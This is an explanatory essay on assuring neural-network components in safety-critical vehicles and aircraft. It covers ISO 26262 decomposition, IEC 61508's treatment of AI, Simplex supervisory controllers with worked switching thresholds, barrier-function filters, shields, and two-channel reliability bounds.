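ISO 26262 can relieve the complex component of more. Its rule of decomposition lets designers divide one requirement between two redundant elements, each with a lower level than the original. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted divisions. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original level:

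| Original level | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D (4) | C + A, B + B, D + QM |
| C (3) | B + A, C + QM |
| B (2) | A + A, B + QM |
| A (1) | A + QM |

Suppose a driverless car must stop before any obstacle in its lane, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. A designer who gives the whole task to a neural network must produce ASIL D evidence for the network. If the designer splits the requirement into two ASIL B requirements, the network still needs ASIL B evidence, which has the same gap in traceability.

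Under the D + QM division, a simple channel measures the distance to the nearest object and brakes when the stopping inequality fails. That channel must meet all the ASIL D requirements. The neural network chooses the speed and the path, and its developers follow ordinary quality practice. The simple channel needs as much evidence as it would have needed alone, but the designer can now use almost any algorithm for the rest of the driving. This rule makes the supervised design attractive more than any statement about AI does.

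*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows this relief only if the elements are "sufficiently independent" and each complies with the original requirement. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if designers cannot find independent elements, both parts keep the original level. In the example, the neural network would then be back at ASIL D.

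The simple channel needs its own distance sensor, its own power supply and a path to the brakes that the network cannot block. If both programs run on one processor, the network must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety* (2018) includes an analysis of dependent failures for this purpose.

Dense fog could also blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment, even though neither is faulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls it "non-trivial" to check the two conditions when the elements have such uncertainties. It suggests analysing numerically how software faults and performance limits interact, using assumptions that a revised standard would have to settle. ISO has listed part 9 for revision since July 2024.

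The standard already recommends several ways of detecting errors, including range checks, plausibility checks and an external monitoring facility. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that these can generally work as well around a learned component as around a programmed one. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) builds its certification argument on this, presenting a monitor as the verifiable safety mechanism responsible for detecting silent failures in the AI component and putting the vehicle into a safe state.

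Reaching a safe state can be harder than these arguments suggest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* objects that the standard tacitly assumes a function can switch itself off when it detects a fault. A driver can take over when cruise control switches off, but a car without a driver has to keep steering. The simple channel may then need to bring the car to the roadside, and each added task makes it more complex.

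### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

Many sector standards build on IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. Its part on software includes a table of design techniques, one of which is artificial intelligence for fault correction. *AI at work* (2021) reports that this technique is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe give the entry for SIL 2 to SIL 4 as NR (not recommended). This is weaker than a ban, because a developer who can justify the technique to the assessor may still use it.

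An explanatory passage elsewhere in the standard is more favourable to AI, describing it as a very efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults because its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications". This reasoning fits older rule-based programs but not neural networks, whose weights are not derived from a specification.

Engineers have interpreted the row in opposite ways. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes it as a sign that the standards do not allow probabilistic behaviour or repeated learning in a safety function, though it presents this as a belief rather than a quotation. Braband and Schäbe argue that the row concerns software that reconfigures a control system after a fault, so it does not apply when AI is the system's normal function. Their reading is closer to the text, since the row mentions only fault correction.

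It doesn't make life much easier for the developer. Braband and Schäbe would still require the AI to be predictable in a statistical sense, and would charge its errors to the budget for dangerous random failures. Suppose that budget is 10⁻⁸ per hour and half of it goes to a network that judges ten images a second. If each of the 36,000 images in an hour is a separate chance to fail, the permitted error rate is

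5 × 10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per image

Braband and Schäbe work with a toy classifier that shows what such a number demands. It sorts objects by a single measurement, which follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. If obstacles tend to have low values and the classifier reports "clear" above a threshold z, it misses an obstacle with probability

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To bring α down to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, the threshold must lie about 7.3 standard deviations above the mean. The calculation is only as good as the assumption that the measurements still follow a normal curve that far out, and no realistic data set has enough points there to check. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. They consider a long operating record as a substitute and give the requirement for SIL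 4 as 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one unit.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the standard's third edition as still in development, with voting on part 1 closing on 13 November 2026. According to its summary of changes, the scope now clarifies the position of AI by "software technology class".

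*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that engineers can develop and review class I algorithms with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A straight line fitted to braking measurements would presumably belong to class I, and a large pedestrian detector to class II or III.

BSI, the British standards body, posted the draft wording of part 1 for comment on its page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. In that draft, the standard applies to class I as it stands and to class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the algorithm. If this wording is kept, the new edition will explicitly allow some learned components for the first time, but it will provide no way for the software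 of the least analysable ones to achieve an integrity level.

### Do the standards prohibit learned inputs to a safety layer?

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose a design in which a verified safety layer uses some of a neural network's output. They write that safety certification standards "prohibit" using unverifiable machine-learning information in such a layer, citing ISO 26262 and DO-178C without naming a clause. Later they say only that designers have traditionally avoided doing so.

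The rules on automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) in ISO 26262 favour simple algorithms without mentioning machine learning. Suppose an ASIL D safety layer brakes for every obstacle near the car. To make it ignore obstacles in the next lane, its designers feed it lane boundaries from a neural network. A misplaced boundary could now make the safety layer ignore an obstacle directly ahead, so meeting the ASIL D requirement depends on the network. The network therefore inherits ASIL D, but it cannot supply the evidence that level requires. Aviation's assurance levels lead to the same result when a level A monitor relies on a level C function.

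The rule applies equally to hand-written software that has not been developed to the required level. It also allows an exception. The lane detector does not inherit the level if the designers can show that no error in the borrowed information can break the safety requirement. A network that could only make the safety layer brake earlier might qualify, provided that needless braking is not itself a hazard. Bansal and colleagues look for conditions like this that would allow the safety layer to use the lane information, and an assessor would have to decide whether their assumptions hold for a real vehicle.

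### Where the AI-specific documents stand

Standards bodies have started to write documents for learned components, and most of these documents keep a conventional safety function alongside them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

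ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from DIN, the German standards body, lists requirements for both architectures and methods in the scope of part 1. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, finished its committee-draft vote only on 11 April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II AI technology.

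*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* applies the scheme to an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps plant operators understand the situation. An independent emergency shutdown system, built on a conventional safety controller, performs the safety function. The AI therefore falls under usage level D, where existing risk-reduction measures suffice and the model may continue to learn in operation.

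For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two older standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system. The last of these adds a step in which engineers allocate safety requirements to that system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says they derive these requirements from sources such as a definition of the input space, safety analyses, and shortcomings found in operation. This partly closes the traceability gap, because the network has written requirements, even if nobody can trace them to its weights.

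*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available summary of the aviation and nuclear documents, but its writers are an interested party because they work for a company that builds AI systems with a separate rule-checking layer. They report that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the 2024 roadmap of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a joint process standard from SAE and EUROCAE (ARP6983/ED-324) all subject learned components to an independent monitor, hard constraints and human supervision. They also report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 gap assessment, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles, citing opacity, rare inputs, shifts in the data and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether an output is right.

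Grosvenor and colleagues claim in their abstract that guidance "now requires" this pattern, but their sources support a weaker claim. They cite concept papers, a roadmap, an unfinished standard, a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a policy memorandum and research papers, and acknowledge that these do not form one certification regime.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Are learned components admitted, and at what level? | Added architecture |
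|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote due to close 13 November | Draft: class I, and class II with extra requirements; no route for class III software | Depends on TS 22440 for class II |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, no requirements | Yes, sorted by class and usage level | Conventional safety function is one of its three cases |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Committee draft | Yes, with requirements | Includes conventional safety functions around AI |
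| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, used with ISO 26262 | Yes; level comes from ISO 26262 | Monitoring in operation |
| EASA guidance | Concept papers | Yes; level not established | Independent monitor, hard limits, human supervision |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Yes; level not established | As for EASA |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | In development | Yes; level not established | As for EASA |
| US nuclear gap assessment | Published 2024, not a rule | Level not established | Physics-based models in safety-significant roles |

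Some safety engineers would drop the fixed link between safety level and method. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says this link hardly works for machine learning, and proposes that developers argue case by case that their chosen measures are sufficient. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses this approach. The approach would allow a wider range of algorithms, but Braband and Schäbe complain that the draft of UL 4600 set out what developers must argue without showing them how.

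### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies committee reached eight findings on learned components in 2025, the last of which is that current ones "fall short of safety-critical standards". The committee attributes this to statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and to the lack of any guarantee that the components will perform consistently across all operating conditions.

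Its other findings show where the ordinary process fails. Learned components have significant error rates, so the wider system must act cautiously when uncertainty is high, which requires sufficiently accurate uncertainty estimates from the components. Engineers have to specify these components by the amount and variety of training data, and test whether they rely on accidental patterns, as one system did when it distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. In an open world, engineers must also keep detecting new things and retraining the components.

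The committee proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and verifying a level of accuracy in each. This would prevent a network's good results in sunshine from offsetting poor results in fog. It does not shorten the tests, because each scenario needs enough samples. The committee also concedes that some of the assumptions cannot be checked before deployment.

One of those assumptions also affects the simple channel, because a proof about braking holds only within its operating envelope and something has to detect when the vehicle has left it. The committee notes that this detector may rely on computer vision, for example to recognise fog or rain. If a learned camera system determines whether the road is dry enough for the stopping formula to apply, the ASIL D channel again depends on a neural network.

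## A simple verified controller that supervises a complex one

ISO 26262 lets designers assign a safety requirement to a simple channel while a complex one does most of the driving, but it does not specify how the two should share control. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) proposes a way to share it that lets designers use a complex program they cannot verify, provided a simple verified one can still guarantee the critical requirement.

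*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, gives Sha's example of a program that has to sort a list. Putting the list in the right order is critical, while speed is only desirable. Engineers have verified a bubble sort but not a quicksort, so they run the quicksort first and pass its output through the bubble sort.

Bubble sort compares neighbouring items, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a whole pass needs no swap. Quicksort picks an item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then does the same to each side. For a million items in random order, quicksort needs about 25 million comparisons on average and bubble sort about a trillion. But if the list is already in order, bubble sort stops after one pass of 999,999 comparisons. Using bubble sort to check quicksort's output therefore adds only about 4% to the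 work when quicksort has sorted the list correctly.

In the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, a student called Joe has a 50% chance of writing quicksort correctly. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. If Joe submits only quicksort, he has a 50% chance of an F, but adding a bubble sort is supposed to make a B his worst result.

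Joe can still fail if his quicksort loses or alters an item. Bubble sort only swaps the items it receives, so it would return a sorted list with the wrong contents. A proof that the output is in order does not rule this out. Pearce (2017) verified a bubble sort that stops after a pass with no swaps. His loop condition is that if a pass has found nothing to swap so far, the list is sorted up to that point. This condition covers the order of the items, not whether they are the original ones.

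Engineers therefore also need to ensure that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. They could let quicksort change the list only through a verified swap operation, which cannot lose anything. Alternatively, they could keep a copy of the input where quicksort cannot access it, and count how often each value occurs in the copy and in the output. If the counts differ, the bubble sort would sort the copy. They also need a timer in case quicksort never finishes, and memory protection so that it cannot overwrite the bubble sort.

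Even then, the answer may arrive too late. If quicksort leaves a million-item list sorted except for the smallest item, which is at the end, bubble sort moves that item forward only one place per pass, so it needs about a million passes. At 100 million comparisons a second, this takes nearly three hours instead of a quarter of a second. If the system has a deadline, speed is part of the critical requirement and bubble sort is an inadequate fallback.

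The example is also out of date, because quicksort is no longer too hard to verify, as *64 versions of algorithm 64, verified* (Filliâtre, 2026) shows. Quicksort was algorithm 64 in an early catalogue of algorithms. The reasoning still applies to programs that nobody can verify yet.

### Complexity and effort

Sha's case for a simple core rests on three assumptions: complex programs have more faults, the last faults are the hardest to find, and every project has a limited budget. A formula consistent with them gives the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing:

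R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Complexity means the number of cases engineers must consider to verify the program, not the number of steps it takes to run. Quicksort, for example, takes fewer steps than bubble sort but is harder to verify.

Suppose a program has a reliability of 0.9 if one team spends the whole budget on it. If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, the reliability of each version falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73. Even if their faults are independent, a majority vote among the three is right about 82% of the time, which is worse than the single program. If a perfect test checked each version's answer and the system tried the next version after a failure, the figure would rise to 98%. But Foo notes that Sha considers both independent faults and perfect tests difficult to achieve in practice.

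Now suppose the designers spend half the budget on the full program and half on a core with a tenth of its complexity. The full program's reliability falls to 0.81, while the core's is about 0.98. If the core alone can meet the safety requirement, the system is safer than the original program even though its complex part fails more often.

These percentages illustrate the argument but do not predict the reliability of any real system. Sha's formula is a convenient one that fits his assumptions, and nobody can measure k or C from a real program. The calculation also assumes that the core can always take over in time, which is the difficult part in a moving machine.

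### The Simplex architecture step by step

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The advanced controller does the work in normal conditions and may be a neural network. The baseline controller is simple and verified, and its designers give up performance to make it stable from as many starting states as possible. The decision module determines which of the two controls the machine. It repeats the same steps at every check:

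1. The sensors report the state of the machine, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out every state the machine could reach before the next check if it carried out that command.
4. If all these states are safe, and the machine would still be in the recoverable region at the next check, the module passes the command on.
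5. If not, the baseline controller takes over and keeps control until a separate condition for returning it holds.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller can keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of safe states. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) gives the example of a car driving at 3 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away. The car is safe now but will hit the wall in one second. The decision module must therefore check that the baseline controller will still be able to keep the car safe after the advanced controller has acted.

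As with the stopping vehicle, the proof uses an invariant, in this case that the machine is in the recoverable region at every check. The baseline controller and any command that passes the test both preserve this invariant, so the proof holds even if the advanced controller chooses its commands at random.

Sha's group at Illinois demonstrated this with Telelab, a real inverted pendulum that people could control over the internet with software they had written. As Foo describes it, users could put bugs in their programs on purpose. Telelab detected the loss of control and switched back to its own controller before the pendulum fell.

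Crenshaw, whose doctoral adviser was Sha, calls the architecture useless for a function that designers cannot divide into a minimal part and a desirable part. Designers can easily divide power steering, because a mechanical link can steer the car without power and the motor only makes the wheel easier to turn. She also notes that a faulty or corrupt sensor would have made the early pendulum prototype fail, because the decision module evaluates only the state it receives.

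She ran into this problem in a laboratory where model cars, tracked by cameras, sometimes collided. She changed the vision system so that it also reported a confidence estimate for each car's location, and the other software stopped a car when its location was uncertain. In her trials, the system then reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. The fix works only if the confidence estimate falls when the reported location is wrong.

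### The switching test for a car and a wall

The inequality that Mitsch and colleagues proved for the stopping vehicle can serve as the switching test. Let T be the time between checks, b the certified braking and a the highest acceleration the advanced controller could cause. A car at speed v and distance d from a wall may stay under the advanced controller only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

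The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. The recoverable region itself is d ≥ v²/(2b).

| At v = 20 m/s, a = 3 m/s², b = 7.5 m/s² | T = 0.1 s | T = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 2.0 m | 10.4 m |
| Braking distance from the new speed | 27.5 m | 30.8 m |
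| Switching threshold | 29.5 m | 41.2 m |
| Braking distance from 20 m/s (recoverable region) | 26.7 m | 26.7 m |

When a car is 28 metres from the wall, the verified controller can still prevent a crash, but it might not be able to if the unverified advanced controller drives for another tenth of a second. A decision module that checks every tenth of a second must therefore switch controllers at that point. One that checks every half second must switch almost 12 metres farther from the wall, so a fast and simple module lets the advanced controller get closer before it has to hand over control.

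The threshold is reliable only if the values of a and b are. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity increases the acceleration by about 1 metre per second squared and reduces the braking by the same amount. The threshold for T = 0.1 then rises to about 34 metres, so a module that does not account for the slope switches 4.5 metres too late.

Returning control to the advanced controller needs a different test from the one used to take it away. Suppose the car is 29.4 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, just below the threshold, and the baseline controller brakes for one interval of a tenth of a second. The car is then 27.44 metres away at 19.25 metres per second, where the threshold is 27.42 metres, so the switching test passes again. If the advanced controller regains control and accelerates at full power, the next check fails, and the car has to brake fully until it stops about 2 centimetres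 from the wall. The car stays safe throughout, but passengers would not accept such abrupt changes between braking and acceleration.

Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin before control returns. Crenshaw suggests that a model car might have to keep 0.5 metres from a track wall under the simple controller and 0.75 metres under the complex one. Designers can also make the baseline controller keep control for a minimum period, called a dwell time. This also helps keep the machine stable, because two controllers that are each stable alone can make it unstable if control passes between them too quickly. But a return condition that is too strict can leave the car stopped in front of the wall, unable to drive away.

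### How engineers prove that a region is recoverable

Engineers can find the stopping region by hand because braking in a straight line is simple. For most machines they need a general method, and the oldest uses a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the baseline controller is in control. If the system starts in the set of states where V ≤ c, it stays there, just as a ball released in a bowl never rises above its starting height.

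A lane-keeping controller shows the calculation. Let e be the car's sideways distance from the centre of the lane in metres and w its sideways speed in metres per second. The baseline controller steers so that the sideways acceleration is −e − w. Take

V = 1.5e² + ew + w²

Working out the rate of change of V under this controller gives −e² − w², which is negative everywhere except at the target. Suppose the car must never be more than 1 metre from the centre. For any given e, V is smallest when w = −e/2, where it equals 1.25e². So V ≤ 1.25 guarantees that e stays between −1 and 1, and the recoverable region is

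1.5e² + ew + w² ≤ 1.25

On a graph of e against w, this is an ellipse, and the decision module can check whether a state is inside it with a few multiplications. A car 0.5 metres off centre and drifting outwards at 0.5 metres per second has V = 0.875, so it is inside. At 0.8 metres with the same drift, V is about 1.6, so the car is outside. By the equations of motion, however, this second car would drift out to only 0.91 metres before returning. The ellipse excludes it because the true recoverable region has a different shape, so the decision module takes control away from the advanced controller unnecessarily.

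For linear systems like this one, engineers can find a suitable V by solving a standard matrix equation, and can use optimisation tools to find the largest ellipse that fits inside the limits. This is harder for nonlinear machines. Foo adds that designers of chemical plants, who often lack a precise model of the process, may have to find the region by experiment. The switching logic would then work the same way, but no proof would support it.

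Reachability analysis can capture more of the true recoverable region. Engineers compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach from a given starting set, instead of looking for a function V. If the computed set stays within the limits and ends up inside a region already proved recoverable, the starting set is recoverable too. The computer encloses the states at each step in a simple shape such as a box. A curved set doesn't fill its box, and the extra space grows from step to step. This "wrapping effect" makes long predictions too pessimistic to be useful.

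*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for a small wheeled robot that follows a path. A method closely related to Lyapunov's first certifies a core region. Reachability analysis then finds more states from which the robot is sure to enter that region, replacing the boxes with polynomials that can follow curved boundaries. The slow calculations take place at design time. In operation, the decision module selects the results that fit the current conditions and can also choose among several baseline controllers.

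Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than 10% of the time between control decisions. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the design also protected a real robot running a controller trained to imitate examples. These experiments support the method for slow path-following. A proof for a car at speed would need a model that includes tyres, load and road surface, and each added variable makes reachability analysis require more computation.

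### Correcting a command instead of switching controllers

A Simplex design takes all control away from the advanced controller when the test fails. A safety filter instead changes the proposed command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each decision, the filter chooses the command u closest to the proposed one that satisfies

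dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive. Far from the edge, h is large and the machine may approach the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall further.

For the car and the wall, h = d − v²/(2b). If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and the car at 20 metres per second, the filter begins to limit full acceleration at 54.7 metres from the wall. At 46.7 metres it allows no acceleration, at 36.7 metres it requires half the certified braking, and at 26.7 metres it requires all of it. The Simplex module does not intervene until 29.5 metres, then brakes fully. The filter is gentler but intervenes much earlier. A larger α delays its intervention; at 10 per second, the filter allows full acceleration until about 29.5 metres. The formula assumes continuous correction, so a filter that acts only every T seconds needs an additional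 margin.

Jäger and colleagues, who favour Simplex, list several weaknesses of these filters. Finding a valid h for a nonlinear machine with limited brakes or motors is still an open problem. The filter must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and for some machines nobody can guarantee how long this takes. When two constraints conflict, there may be no permitted command. Small changes near the edge can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

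Some designs blend the two controllers' commands and give the baseline controller more weight as danger increases. This makes the transition smoother, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the blended command can steer the vehicle straight into it.

A shield does a similar job for a system that chooses among a limited number of actions. Zheng and colleagues distinguish it from switching because a shield can reject or modify an action without replacing the controller. A typical shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W, the largest set of safe states in which the system always has an action that keeps it in the set. A computer can find W by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly deleting those with no action guaranteed to keep the system in the remaining set, until every remaining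 state has such an action.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares that ends at a wall. Each turn, it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. From speed 3, it needs 2 + 1 = 3 free squares to stop. With 6 squares left, keeping speed 3 leaves exactly the 3 squares it needs, so the shield allows it. Speeding up to 4 leaves 2 squares when the robot would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the shield blocks it. The advanced controller can still choose between slowing down and keeping its speed, whereas a Simplex module would hand over to the baseline controller after any attempt to speed up. The method is exact, but the number of states to list grows very quickly with each added variable.

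### When engineers may multiply two probabilities

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of a neural network and its supervisor, because some situations are usually difficult for both. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, each component fails in 10% of those, and neither fails in the rest. Each then has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the product is one in a million. But both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, which is 1 in 10,000, or 100 times more often than the product suggests. The general formula for the probability of joint failure is

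pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pfd means probability of failure on demand, and θA and θB are the chances that each component fails in a particular situation. The covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. Engineers seldom know it.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of the reactor's two protection systems can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults.

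Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different number for the simple channel B. Instead of asking how often it fails, they ask for the probability pB that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. For the complex channel A they keep the ordinary probability pA of failing on a random demand. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
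2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of joint failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether A fails on this demand. The two events are independent, and the bound is pA × pB.

The bound holds even in difficult situations, because it already covers the worst case, in which B, if it has any fault, fails every time A does. Engineers can estimate pA by testing, down to about 1 in 10,000, and they base pB on the proof and the simplicity of the design. This suits a learned component, since nobody has to claim that the network is ultra-reliable.

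The assessors don't know either number exactly, however, and doubt about one can affect the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, confirm that the product bound does not remove this dependence between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a probability C that a shared cause defeats both channels:

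P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessors' estimates assuming no shared cause. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C. Even if PA and PB both improved to 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the total would not fall below 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby admit that this could be a reason to distrust claims of ultra-high reliability, or a sign that their treatment of C is too crude.

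The value of PB, the probability that the verified channel is imperfect, is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a carefully verified channel, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a probability. A single failure in the final tests proves that the channel is imperfect, and its developers then have to replace it and start the argument again.

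### What false alarms add

A reactor can shut down and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a design in which a complex channel does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm when it violates a safety property. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + FA × PB₁

where FA is the failure rate of the complex channel, PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that makes it miss failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by parts the two channels share, such as a sensor. In a Simplex design, PB₁ has to cover both the decision module and the baseline controller, because a correct alarm is no use if the car then brakes badly.

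Suppose the advanced controller would cause an accident once in 1,000 hours and PB₁ is 10⁻³. The second term is then one in a million per hour. But if both channels rely on a distance sensor that gives a dangerous reading once in 100,000 hours, the first term is ten times larger than the second, and improving the proof makes almost no difference. This is one reason Bansal and colleagues, among others, have extended Simplex from control to perception.

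The monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. This risk did not exist before the designers added it. If c₁ is the cost of a missed failure and c₂ the cost of a false alarm, the total risk per hour is at most

c₁(M₁ + FA × PB₁) + c₂(M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂)

PB₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that causes false alarms, FB₂ is how often such a monitor would raise them, and M₂ covers false alarms caused by shared parts. If a false alarm only prompts a pilot to check the fuel, modest values are enough. If a false alarm can cause an accident, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that FB₂ is small. A car braking fully on a motorway for no reason is closer to this second case.

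A monitor can work exactly as specified and still cause harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank during the recovery. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specified roll-rate threshold was a poor indicator of a faulty connection.

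Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two fuel control computers on this type of aircraft compare their condition, and whichever seems healthier controls the pumps. That computer was issuing correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded it unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false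 alarms.

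## Why safety patterns resemble deterministic software

A safety pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that prevents a fault in one of them from causing an accident. The monitors and fallback controllers in Simplex designs look much like the control software engineers wrote before neural networks became common. Serban explains in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that if designers choose a less powerful algorithm because they can verify it, the resulting safety patterns will be "more similar to deterministic software".

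Serban is thinking of systems that can tolerate no uncertainty, such as the planning software of a spacecraft too far from Earth to wait for instructions, and considers this approach almost impossible for complicated tasks at present. But similar reasoning applies when a neural network stays in the system and a simpler component takes responsibility for safety:

1. A safety claim that must hold for every permitted input can rest only on components that engineers can verify.
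2. Engineers can verify a component most easily if it has a short list of states, explicit thresholds, a bounded running time and a fixed response to a failed check.
3. Designers therefore build the component that carries the safety claim with those features.
4. The claim must hold whatever the neural network outputs, so the proof contains nothing about the network.

Protection relays, which disconnect electrical equipment when something goes wrong, have these features. Suppose a relay must switch off a motor if the current stays above 400 amperes for 0.2 seconds. It has three states: normal, timing and tripped. The timer starts when the current rises above 400 amperes and resets if it falls below. If the timer reaches 0.2 seconds, the relay opens the circuit and keeps it open until a person resets the relay. An engineer can list every possible transition on a single page and check each one.

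The switching test in a Simplex design can have the same structure. Its proof covers every command the network could propose, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Determinism alone would not make this possible, since a trained network with fixed weights is also deterministic. Safety patterns resemble deterministic software that people can analyse completely.

### Five patterns compared

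Fenn and colleagues, from organizations including BAE Systems and NASA's Ames Research Center, examined what happens when designers put a learned component into aviation's standard safety patterns. The table compares three of those patterns with two used for robots, laboratories and software agents.

| Pattern | What determines the final output | What the safety claim relies on | Typical failure |
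|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The learned component | The learned component | Its errors go straight to the machine |
| Active-monitor pair | The learned component, unless a monitor blocks it | The monitor, its inputs and its definition of a valid output | The monitor misses an error, or blocks a good output and leaves the machine without the function |
| Backup channel | The main channel until it reports a fault, then the backup | The main channel's fault detection, and the backup | The main channel is wrong but reports no fault |
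| Rule gate on proposed actions | Fixed rules that permit or refuse each action | The rules, the data they test, and the absence of any way around the gate | The rules permit a harmful action, or the data are wrong |
| Isolated execution domains | Code in the protected domain | The isolation, and the monitor inside the protected domain | The isolation fails, or the monitor is inadequate |

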